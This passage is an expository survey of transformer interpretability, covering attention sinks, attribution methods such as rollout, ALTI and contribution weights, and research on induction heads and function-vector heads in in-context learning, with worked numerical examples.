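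The small value vector is as necessary as the large weight. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the triangle inequality to show that a head's output can be no longer than the weighted average of the lengths of its values, so attending mostly to short values guarantees a small update. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove the converse. If a sink takes at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, the output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value is longer than $V$, then the sink's value vector $v_s$ satisfies

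$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}$$

If the sink receives 90 percent of the attention and the output is at most a tenth as long as the longest value vector, the sink's value vector can be at most 22 percent as long as the longest one.

### Weighting by the length of the value

The simplest correction replaces the raw weight with the length of the contribution, $A_{ij}\,\|W_O W_V x_j\|$. With this measure, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the short vectors of BERT's separators largely cancel their large weights (the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69). This supported an earlier suggestion that BERT attends to separators as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. In a German–English translation model, this measure also gave more accurate word alignments than the raw weights.

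Decoder models follow the same pattern. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, examined five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. The sink's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as the median value vector in the same head.

But a small value vector multiplied by a very large attention weight can still give the largest product. Mudarisov and colleagues looked for the token with the largest product at each position, using value vectors before the output matrix. The sink was the most frequent such token in about 51 percent of the heads of Gemma 7B and 60 percent of those of LLaMA-3.2-1B. So this correction shrinks the bright stripe but doesn't always remove it. It also ignores direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other both count as large contributions. It covers only one attention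 layer and leaves out the feedforward layers and all later computation.

### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, dealt with a different problem, the mixing of tokens across layers. They wanted to trace attention from a high layer back to the input tokens. They first averaged the heads of each layer into one pattern $W$, then added the residual connection, which carries each position's own vector forward:

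$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the top layer down to the first. Take a model with two layers and three tokens, where each row shows how one position distributes its attention:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

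Adding the residual connection and multiplying gives

$$A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.1 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.58 & 0.42 & 0 \\ 0.40 & 0.24 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

In layer 2, the last position attends to the second token with a weight of 0.6 and to the first with only 0.2. Rollout nevertheless ranks the first token highest, at 0.40. This score is the sum of 0.10 directly from the first position in layer 2, 0.12 through the second position (0.3 × 0.4), and 0.18 already present at the last position after layer 1 (0.6 × 0.3).

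Attention flow treats the same numbers as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each input token to the position of interest. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so in this example the first token gets 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.7, the second 0.4 and the third 0.6. These figures are upper limits and need not sum to 1.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, raw attention correlated with these changes at 0.29, rollout at 0.71 and flow at 0.70. The improvement nearly vanished on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, where they used gradients instead of word replacement and found last-layer correlations of 0.09 for raw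 attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Neither method uses the value vectors. If the first token in the example is a sink with a value near zero, most of its 0.40 does not reflect information the token contributed, and multiplying through more layers increases the error. Abnar and Zuidema tested models that read in both directions, but warned that in a model that reads left to right, both methods will favor early tokens because more positions can attend to them. They recommended correcting for this first.

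Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, raised two further objections. Rollout gives the same map whichever answer one wants to explain, so an image with a cat and a dog gets one map for both. It also cannot tell evidence for an answer from evidence against it. Their alternative multiplies each head's pattern, entry by entry, by a gradient and a relevance score for one chosen answer:

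$$\bar A = I + \operatorname{mean}_h\big(\nabla A_h \odot R_h\big)^+$$

In this formula, $\nabla A_h$ is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the attention weights of head $h$, and $R_h$ is the relevance that the method passes back to those weights from the output. The plus sign sets negative products to zero. The method then multiplies the layers' matrices as in rollout. The resulting map now depends on the answer, but it still omits evidence against that answer.

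### Adding direction

ALTI, short for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions, combines the two lines of work. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, split the output of a whole attention block, including the residual connection and the rescaling of vectors, into one vector $T_i(x_j)$ for each token plus a constant. A token's share depends on how close its vector comes to the full output $y_i$:

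$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_k)\|_1\big)}$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. ALTI then multiplies the matrices of shares through the layers, as rollout does with attention weights. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) extends ALTI to translation models, separating the influence of the source sentence from that of the translation generated so far.

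Suppose three tokens supply the vectors (3, 0), (2, 0) and (−1, 0), which sum to an output of (4, 0). Their distances from the output are 1, 2 and 5, so ALTI gives them shares of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The third token gets a share of 0 even though it changed the output from (5, 0) to (4, 0). ALTI also leaves out the feedforward layers. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) includes them by setting a token's value vector to zero and measuring how far the complete layer's outputs move.

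To keep the sign, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how much of a token's vector lies along the head's output. For $\tilde v_j = W_O W_V x_j$ and head output $o_i$, the contribution weight is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i, A_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = A_{ij} \cdot \frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

These numbers sum to 1 but can be negative. In the example, they are 0.75, 0.5 and −0.25. A second version uses the combined output of all heads in the layer.

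For tokens after the first in Llama 3.1 8B, the attention weight alone explained 45 percent of the variance in contribution weights. Multiplying the attention weight by length raised this to 58 percent, and multiplying it by the cosine instead raised it to 83 percent, so direction mattered more than length. For the first token, the attention weight explained only 8 percent.

These percentages cannot show that the measure is right, because its definition includes all three factors. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure by setting the highest- or lowest-ranked values to zero in every layer of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Contribution weights were better than raw or length-weighted ones at predicting which removals would hurt the models' text predictions. The main comparison left the sinks in place, because removing them does disproportionate damage.

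Even a signed measure of this kind covers only the attention layer. In the earlier toy example, *The cat sat*, *cat* has a contribution weight of 0.88 but no effect on the logit.

### Sinks in images

The clearest recent measurements come from vision-language models, which convert an image into a few thousand tokens and process them together with text. Many tools treat the attention from a question to the image tokens as a record of which parts of the image the model used. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied ten such models on questions about small objects in large images. It counted an image token as a sink if the token received at least 100 times the average attention and lay outside the object in question. In seven models, these sinks received a substantial share of the attention within the image. The table shows the layer where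 that share was largest.

| Model | Sinks' share of attention within the image | Length of sinks' contribution relative to the whole output | Cosine between outputs with and without sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.994 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.991 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.983 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
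| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.02 |

In the first four models, sinks receive 0.29 to 0.77 of the attention within the image but supply only 0.03 to 0.16 of the output vector's length. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because the attention shares cover only the image, while the output also includes contributions from the text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the first text token alone receives about three quarters of the question's attention. The value vectors are better evidence that sinks contribute little. In these four models, a sink's value was less than a tenth as long as the median image value and pointed in much the same direction as the value of the text's sink.

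Zhang and colleagues then found that an image token becomes a sink when its key points in the same direction as the text sink's key. When they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91 to 97 percent of the attention within the image. When they shifted the image sinks' keys along this direction to the median of the image keys, most of the attention went back to the text sink. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points, and the probabilities for the first answer token hardly changed.

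Gemma 4's attention plot looks similar, but the image tokens that receive much of the attention also contribute much to the output. In most layers, each token can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, so the question cannot attend to the text sink before a large image. A few image tokens receive the attention instead, and their value vectors have ordinary lengths. Their contribution is at least as long as the entire output, because other contributions partly cancel it. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image enough for the whole prompt to fit in the window, 37 to 49 percent of the question's attention moved to the text before the image. Shrinking also made the image coarser, so the window may not explain the whole change.

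### Doing nothing or suppressing other tokens

On the no-op account, a head puts attention it doesn't need on a sink. Fesser and colleagues tested this in vision transformers, using sinks with very short value vectors. Setting those vectors to zero, or replacing them with a sink's value vector from another image, barely changed the final image vectors. Giving the sink an ordinary value vector or blocking attention to it did much more damage. Both results are consistent with a sink that adds nothing itself and keeps attention away from other tokens.

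The same models also contained sinks with values of normal length, which sent nearly the same vector to every position. Fesser and colleagues call these broadcast sinks. Setting their values to zero changed the final vectors substantially, but replacing each value with the head's average sink value had a much smaller effect. The vector they broadcast was therefore mostly constant and carried little information about the particular image.

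Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that sinks in language models actively suppress other tokens. They found that the first token's value has a cosine of about −0.2 with the values of other tokens, which have a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Small weights on many loosely related tokens would therefore add up to a drift in a shared direction, which the sink would reduce. To test this, they gradually reduced the first token's value to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's predictions got steadily worse, which should hardly happen if that value had no effect. Mudarisov and colleagues found similar negative cosines in all five of their models and also interpret the sink as a learned subtraction.

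Cunningham and Muça Cirone also point to how the length of a head's output changes as the sink's weight $\alpha$ grows. They approximate it by

$$\|o_i\| \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2 \|\tilde v_1\|^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

where $\tilde v_1$ is the sink's value, $\kappa$ is the average length of the other values, and $\gamma$ is the average dot product between the sink's value and theirs. The output is shortest at some $\alpha$ below 1, which they attribute to the opposing directions. But the formula gives such a minimum whenever $\gamma$ is less than $\|\tilde v_1\|^2$, so a sink at right angles to the other values would produce one too. The cancellation can also be small. With $\kappa = 1$, a sink value of length 0.2 and a cosine of −0.2, the shortest output is 0.185, at $\alpha = 0.93$, compared with 0.2 when the sink takes all the attention.

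Another of their tests has a similar weakness. After they set the sink's value to zero, the heads' small outputs all moved into the range of directions typical of the other tokens. This is almost inevitable, because the remaining output is an average of those tokens' values.

The drop in prediction quality counts against a pure no-op, but it doesn't establish suppression. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) treats the sink's value as a shared bias that the head adds at every position. Later layers could come to depend on this bias whether or not it cancels any noise, so setting it to zero could worsen predictions even if the sink suppresses nothing. Replacing the first token's value with its average over many texts wouldn't distinguish these explanations either, because a fixed vector can also subtract from what the other tokens contribute.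 A sharper test would keep the value's length and reverse only the part that opposes the other tokens.

Zhang and colleagues' key edit shows that image sinks are dispensable when attention can return to the text sink. It leaves the text sink in place, so it doesn't decide between the accounts for language models. In the four models where they made this case, the text sink's contribution was 0.38 to 0.66 times the length of the head's output, which is not negligible by that measure. The no-op account explains well why sinks receive so much attention, but it is less convincing as a claim that their values never matter.

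A model can also depend on its attention sink even when many of the heads that use it are expendable. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes heads that attend mostly to the first token as often redundant, but notes that removing that token at inference can badly degrade the model's output.

### What happens to the maps when sinks go

Designers can give heads another way to do nothing. One proposal adds a constant to the softmax denominator:

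$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

If the weights don't have to sum to 1, they can all approach zero when all scores are very negative, and no token has to absorb the rest. This should make a map easier to read, because the total of each row shows how active the head is at that position. A gate, which is a learned number that scales the head's output after attention, also makes sinks less necessary, but it can make a map misleading. The weights still sum to 1 when the gate is nearly closed, so a head can show a sharp pattern and add almost nothing to the output. A reader would need to multiply the weights by the gate.

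Removing one kind of sink can also produce more of another. Fesser and colleagues trained large vision transformers with and without gates. Gating cut no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but raised broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. The gated model's attention maps therefore had more bright stripes, but these marked tokens whose values reached the output. Adding a separate channel for information shared by all positions, and a penalty that discouraged attention from carrying that information, reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53 per image. Without gates, the same channel and penalty left only 0.04 broadcast sinks per image but lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, from 60.2 to 54.9 percent. Adding registers, which are extra tokens meant to hold the sinks, mostly moved the stripes to those tokens.

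Fesser and colleagues did not test whether people or programs could read the new maps better, but Zhang and colleagues did for their key edit, which changes only the keys and requires no retraining. In the four models with full attention and strong image sinks, the most-attended image token never lay on the object in question before the edit, but did in 16 to 72 percent of images after it. The object gained no attention, but the sinks no longer ranked above it.

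Zhang and colleagues also used the raw and cleaned maps to give models a second look at the most-attended region of an image when the models were uncertain. In the seven models where they tested both, choosing the region from the cleaned map raised accuracy by an average of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for the raw map. For Qwen3-VL-8B on one benchmark, the region chosen from the raw map missed the object in 78 percent of second looks, and the region from the cleaned map missed it in 10 percent.

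Simply deleting the brightest tokens from the map worked less well. In the Qwen3-based models with strong sinks, it recovered less than half of the improvement. In the three models with weak or no sinks, between 25 and 86 percent of the tokens above the cutoff lay on the object itself, so deleting them removed what the map was supposed to find.

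## Induction heads and how they are detected

When no token is relevant to an attention head, it can attend to a sink, so its pattern is most informative when it attends elsewhere. Induction heads are the best-known example. If the current token appeared earlier in the text, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes the model more likely to predict that token again. Otherwise, it uses the start of the text as a sink. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in 2021, in models with two attention layers and no feedforward layers. An induction head's attention pattern correctly shows which token it copies, but how it locates that token depends on a second head, whose pattern looks unremarkable.

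### Two heads working together

Suppose the text is *Aunt Rosa sang while Aunt* and each word is one token. The obvious next word is *Rosa*. Researchers write this kind of repetition as [A][B] … [A] → [B], with *Aunt* as A and *Rosa* as B.

First, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The residual vector at *Rosa* then encodes both *Rosa* and the fact that the previous token was *Aunt*. The head writes the previous token's identity in separate directions of the residual stream, so the two don't get mixed up.

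The induction head is in a later layer. At the second *Aunt*, its query encodes the current token. Its keys come from the directions that the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at *Rosa* encodes *Aunt* and the key at *sang* encodes *Rosa*. The query matches the key at *Rosa*, so the head attends there. Its OV circuit then reads the identity of the token at that position, *Rosa*, and raises that token's logit.

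Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because an earlier head's output changes a later head's keys. (Q-composition and V-composition are the equivalents for queries and values.) Let $e_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$, and let the superscript $p$ mark the matrices of the previous-token head. If that head puts all its weight on the preceding token, and we ignore all other heads, the vector at position $j$ becomes $x_j = e_j + W_O^p W_V^p e_{j-1}$. With a query that reads only the current token $e_i$, the induction head's score before scaling is

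$$(W_Q e_i)^\top W_K x_j = e_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, e_j \;+\; e_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_O^p W_V^p\, e_{j-1}$$

The first term compares the current token with the token at $j$, and the second compares it with the token before $j$. In an induction head, the second term dominates and is large when the two tokens are the same.

In real models, an induction head can rely on more than one earlier head. Elhage and colleagues first reported that the induction heads in their two-layer model read from a single earlier head. They later found a bug in their code, and the corrected figures showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

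Induction heads show that attention patterns can both inform and mislead. An induction head's pattern explains many predictions directly, because the model predicts the token the head attended to. But in an example where *Aunt* appears twice, the pattern shows no strong link from the second *Aunt* to the first, although the match depends on the first. The previous-token head's pattern shows only that each token attends to the one before it, not that the copied information will affect where another head attends. Gradient-based methods can also miss this dependence. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes in the key barely alter the weights, so these methods give the preceding token little credit.

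### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, no earlier head has written anything, so $x_j = e_j$ and the second term disappears. The score between *Aunt* and *Rosa* is then the same whether *Rosa* originally followed *Aunt* or *Uncle*. Positional information doesn't help, because a head can use it to determine how far away a token is but not which token came before it.

One-layer models instead attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and copy them. They come close to induction in one special case, when the tokenizer splits a word in some positions but not others. For example, *Ralph* may be one token after a space but two tokens, *R* and *alph*, at the start of a paragraph. Some heads attend from *R* back to an earlier *Ralph* and predict *alph*. This works only for words whose pieces the head learned in training, whereas an induction head can complete pairs of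 tokens that never appeared together in training.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key before it, using a learned number $\alpha$:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The key can now encode the preceding token without relying on another head. With this change, one-layer models learned to use earlier text much better, which ordinary one-layer models never learn to do. Two-layer models with the change learned it earlier in training.

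Induction heads can also work through Q-composition, which, like K-composition, needs two layers. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this in GPT-2, which adds position information to the residual stream. An earlier head attends from the second *Aunt* to the first and copies its position. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward by one, so the head attends to *Rosa*. Models that use RoPE lack the position information this mechanism requires.

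### Testing for prefix matching and copying

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two behaviors on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current token at its earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and it raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Using random tokens rules out heads that only attend to plausible next words.

The prefix-matching score is the average attention weight on the right token. For a sequence of $n$ random tokens written twice, it is

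$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_{n+i,\;i+1}$$

The sequence *fox lamp tide fox lamp tide* has $n = 3$. The table shows a made-up head's attention from the second half, with the weights that count toward the score in bold.

| Attending from | *fox* (1) | *lamp* (2) | *tide* (3) | *fox* (4) | *lamp* (5) | *tide* (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *fox* (4) | 0.05 | **0.90** | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
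| *lamp* (5) | 0.10 | 0.05 | **0.80** | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 |
| *tide* (6) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 | **0.70** | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The score is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.80. A head that always attends to the previous token, or always to the earlier copy of the current token, would score 0. A head that spreads its attention evenly would score 0.21 here, but only about 0.014 on a sequence of 50 tokens written twice, so researchers use longer sequences. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 random tokens four times. They put a start-of-text token in front because, without it, some heads that matched prefixes in real text scored abnormally low.

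The score uses only attention weights, so it doesn't show what information the head copies or whether later layers use that information. It also can't distinguish K-composition from the mechanism in GPT-2. A head that matches words by meaning in ordinary text might not respond to random tokens.

The copying test instead measures the head's output. Olsson and colleagues took the head's direct logit attribution for each token, subtracted the average and set negative values to zero. They then computed the attended token's share of the remaining increase and rescaled it so that 1 means only that token rose and −1 means only others did.

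Many heads that pass the copying test are not induction heads. The test also misses heads whose output needs further processing. For example, one head in a 13-billion-parameter model matched words across English, French and German sentences. It scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, and Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers complete the translation.

### Reading the weights instead

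Elhage and colleagues' eigenvalue test needs no text. For copying, it uses the matrix $M = W_U W_O W_V W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. This matrix gives how attending to any token changes the logit of every token. An eigenvector of $M$ is a combination of tokens that $M$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to the combination raises that combination's logits. The test divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values, which gives 1 when they are all positive.

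For prefix matching, the corresponding matrix comes from the second term of the induction head's score:

$$W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_O^p W_V^p W_E$$

Positive eigenvalues here mean that the head tends to attend more to positions where the preceding token equals the current one. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues on both tests. They noted that selecting these heads for strong composition with an earlier head did not make this result circular, since strong composition could just as well have produced negative eigenvalues.

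Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee copying of every token. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

An OV circuit over a two-token vocabulary can have eigenvalues 1 and 2, and so a perfect copying score, even if attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying on average.

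The weight-based measure of prefix matching covers only one route, from the embeddings through a previous-token head. It would miss GPT-2's alternative mechanism and anything that passes through feedforward layers. Olsson and colleagues found that the weight-based measures correlated well with the behavioral scores in small attention-only models, where these complications don't arise.

None of these tests measures how much of a head's usefulness comes from the described behavior. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research measured this in a replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Scherlis reported replacing a head's attention scores in two-layer models with idealized ones and comparing the resulting drop in performance with the drop from ablating the head. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99 percent of the previous-token head's value. For the induction head, attending only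 to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65 percent, and adding matches on two consecutive tokens recovered another 10 percentage points. The remaining quarter or so of the induction head's value therefore depended on attention that the simple description leaves out.

### The 2022 case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text without changing its parameters. They studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and ran more than 50,000 attention head ablations.

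"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines the in-context learning score as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a more negative score means the extra context helped more. In models with at least two layers, the improvement from token 50 to token 500 rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. An improvement of 0.4 multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 1.5 on average.

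Induction heads formed in the same period. The researchers call this a phase change, and it caused a visible bump in the overall training loss. One-layer models showed neither the bump nor induction heads.

Both the models' improvements and their new errors fit the proposed mechanism. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at predicting *leys*, the last piece of *Dursleys*, in a later occurrence of the name. They became worse at predicting *Potter* in the first *Mrs Potter*, because *Dursley* had followed *Mrs* both earlier times.

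The timing could still be a coincidence. Models may have learned in this period to combine heads across layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with other useful mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so they could not date the changes precisely.

The ablations are stronger evidence. Olsson and colleagues mainly used pattern-preserving ablation, which sets one head's output to zero while keeping the attention patterns from an intact run. This removes what the head contributes to later values and to the prediction but keeps its influence on where later heads attend. A previous-token head can therefore look unimportant even if an induction head cannot work without it. A full ablation, which lets later patterns change, would reveal that dependence.

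In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Ablating most other heads made the score look better, probably because it damaged ordinary prediction and left more for context to improve. With feedforward layers, the ablations are harder to interpret, because removing a head can disrupt a feedforward layer that never needed the head's information. The researchers ran no ablations on their larger models, and they graded their own evidence accordingly:

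| Induction heads account for | Small models, attention only | Small models with feedforward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence for large models also includes examples of individual heads. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the random-token tests and also handled lines such as *April frog: 0* and *blue cherry: 3*, where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. On similar problems, about 65 percent of the head's attention from the colon went to examples of the right category. This suggests a fuzzier kind of induction that matches categories instead of exact tokens. Researchers later found evidence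 of it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But a few chosen heads cannot show how much of in-context learning works this way.

After the phase change, the score was about the same for models of all sizes, even though large models predict better at every position. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the range of positions the score covers.

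### Removing induction heads from larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran the missing ablations on two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They measured few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several solved examples followed by a new case. In one task, the model had to label letter sequences *Foo* if they repeated a pair, as in *X H X H*, and *Bar* if they were random. Other tasks used different letter patterns or paired categories of words, such as a fruit followed by an animal. Without examples, the models performed at about chance.

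They ranked heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1 percent with averages over other texts. This affected about 10 of Llama's 1,024 heads and 23 of InternLM2's 2,304. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers. They also tried attention knockout, which stopped the top heads from attending to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one but left the heads otherwise intact. The table gives accuracy in percent with ten examples, where chance is 50.

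| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% ablated | Induction pattern blocked in top 1% | Random 1% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated pair | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama, repeated letter | 91.5 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 86.5 |
| Llama, mirrored letters | 80.4 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 74.6 |
| Llama, word categories | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 |
| InternLM2, repeated pair | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 |
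| InternLM2, repeated letter | 88.5 | 70.3 | 69.9 | 87.1 |
| InternLM2, mirrored letters | 75.3 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 74.3 |
| InternLM2, word categories | 95.6 | 90.0 | 88.2 | 94.6 |

Ablating the top 1 percent of heads lowered performance by up to 31.6 percentage points in Llama and 18.2 in InternLM2, far more than random ablations did. Ablating the top 3 percent lowered it by up to 39.8 and 36.0 points, respectively. On word categories, Llama lost only about 3 points when 1 percent of heads were ablated but 30 when 3 percent were, so the next-highest-scoring heads were probably enough to do the task without the top 1 percent.

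Blocking the induction pattern in 1 percent of heads lowered performance roughly as much as ablating those heads. In these tasks, the attention pattern was therefore a good indicator of which connections the heads depended on.

On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. In judging whether sentences were subjective, ablating the 1 percent of Llama's heads with the highest prefix-matching scores removed 63.8 percent of that improvement, while ablating random heads removed 11.8 percent. On film-review sentiment, ablating the high-scoring heads removed more than the entire improvement. On hate-speech detection, however, it removed no more of the improvement than ablating random heads did.

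Crosbie and Shutova caution that a high prefix-matching score is only a proxy for being an induction head, and that their ablations cannot rule out other mechanisms.

### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested one such mechanism, function-vector heads. The outputs of these heads supply a function vector, which is a compact representation of a task, such as giving a word's opposite. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without useful examples.

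To find them, the researchers average a head's output $\bar a^t$ over correct prompts for a task $t$. They then make a corrupted prompt $\tilde p$ by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. The head's score is how much the model's output for the correct answer $y$ increases when they insert the averaged output:

$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^t)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

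This score comes from an intervention and doesn't depend on where the head attends, so a head could in principle have a high score and an uninformative attention pattern.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2 percent of heads by each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the others. The scores were still correlated, and in most models the heads in each group ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

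A simple ablation can therefore attribute the effect of one type of head to the other. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads without correcting for this, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. When they spared the top function-vector heads, in models with over a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy no more than ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two types' effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, the effects were similar.

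The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their causal effect on few-shot answers, although they used different tasks for selection and testing. They selected induction heads by attention weights on random tokens. A score based on effects unsurprisingly predicts effects better than one based on weights. Still, this difference in selection doesn't explain why induction heads did no better than random ones in the larger models.

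In training snapshots of the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared and kept rising afterwards, as this account would predict. Alternatively, some heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, since function-vector heads with low induction scores also matter. Preventing induction heads from forming during training would be a more direct test.

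### Two meanings of in-context learning

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Olsson and colleagues measured how much the loss falls as a text gets longer, while Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy after ten examples. In a novel, the 500th token is easier to predict partly because names and phrases recur, and induction heads are well suited to predicting such repetition. When the examples show words paired with their opposites, the model has to work out the task from them, and the answer for a new word usually isn't in the prompt to copy.

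Yin and Steinhardt evaluated their ablations with both measures and got different results. In models with over 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected the loss measure more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank in larger models. For few-shot accuracy, function-vector heads mattered more. The 2022 and 2025 findings can therefore both be right. Yin and Steinhardt propose calling the older measure "token-loss difference" to avoid confusion.

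Crosbie and Shutova also tested few-shot accuracy, so the choice of measure doesn't explain why their results differ. One possible reason is that some of the heads they ablated were also function-vector heads. Another is that the labels *Foo* and *Bar* appear throughout the prompts in their tasks, so a head that copies the right label can supply the answer directly.

Their attention knockout doesn't settle the matter either, because it blocked attention to the labels, among other tokens, and a function-vector head would probably also need to attend to the labels to identify the task. Repeating the Llama-3-8B ablations while sparing the function-vector heads would show how much of the loss is due to induction alone.

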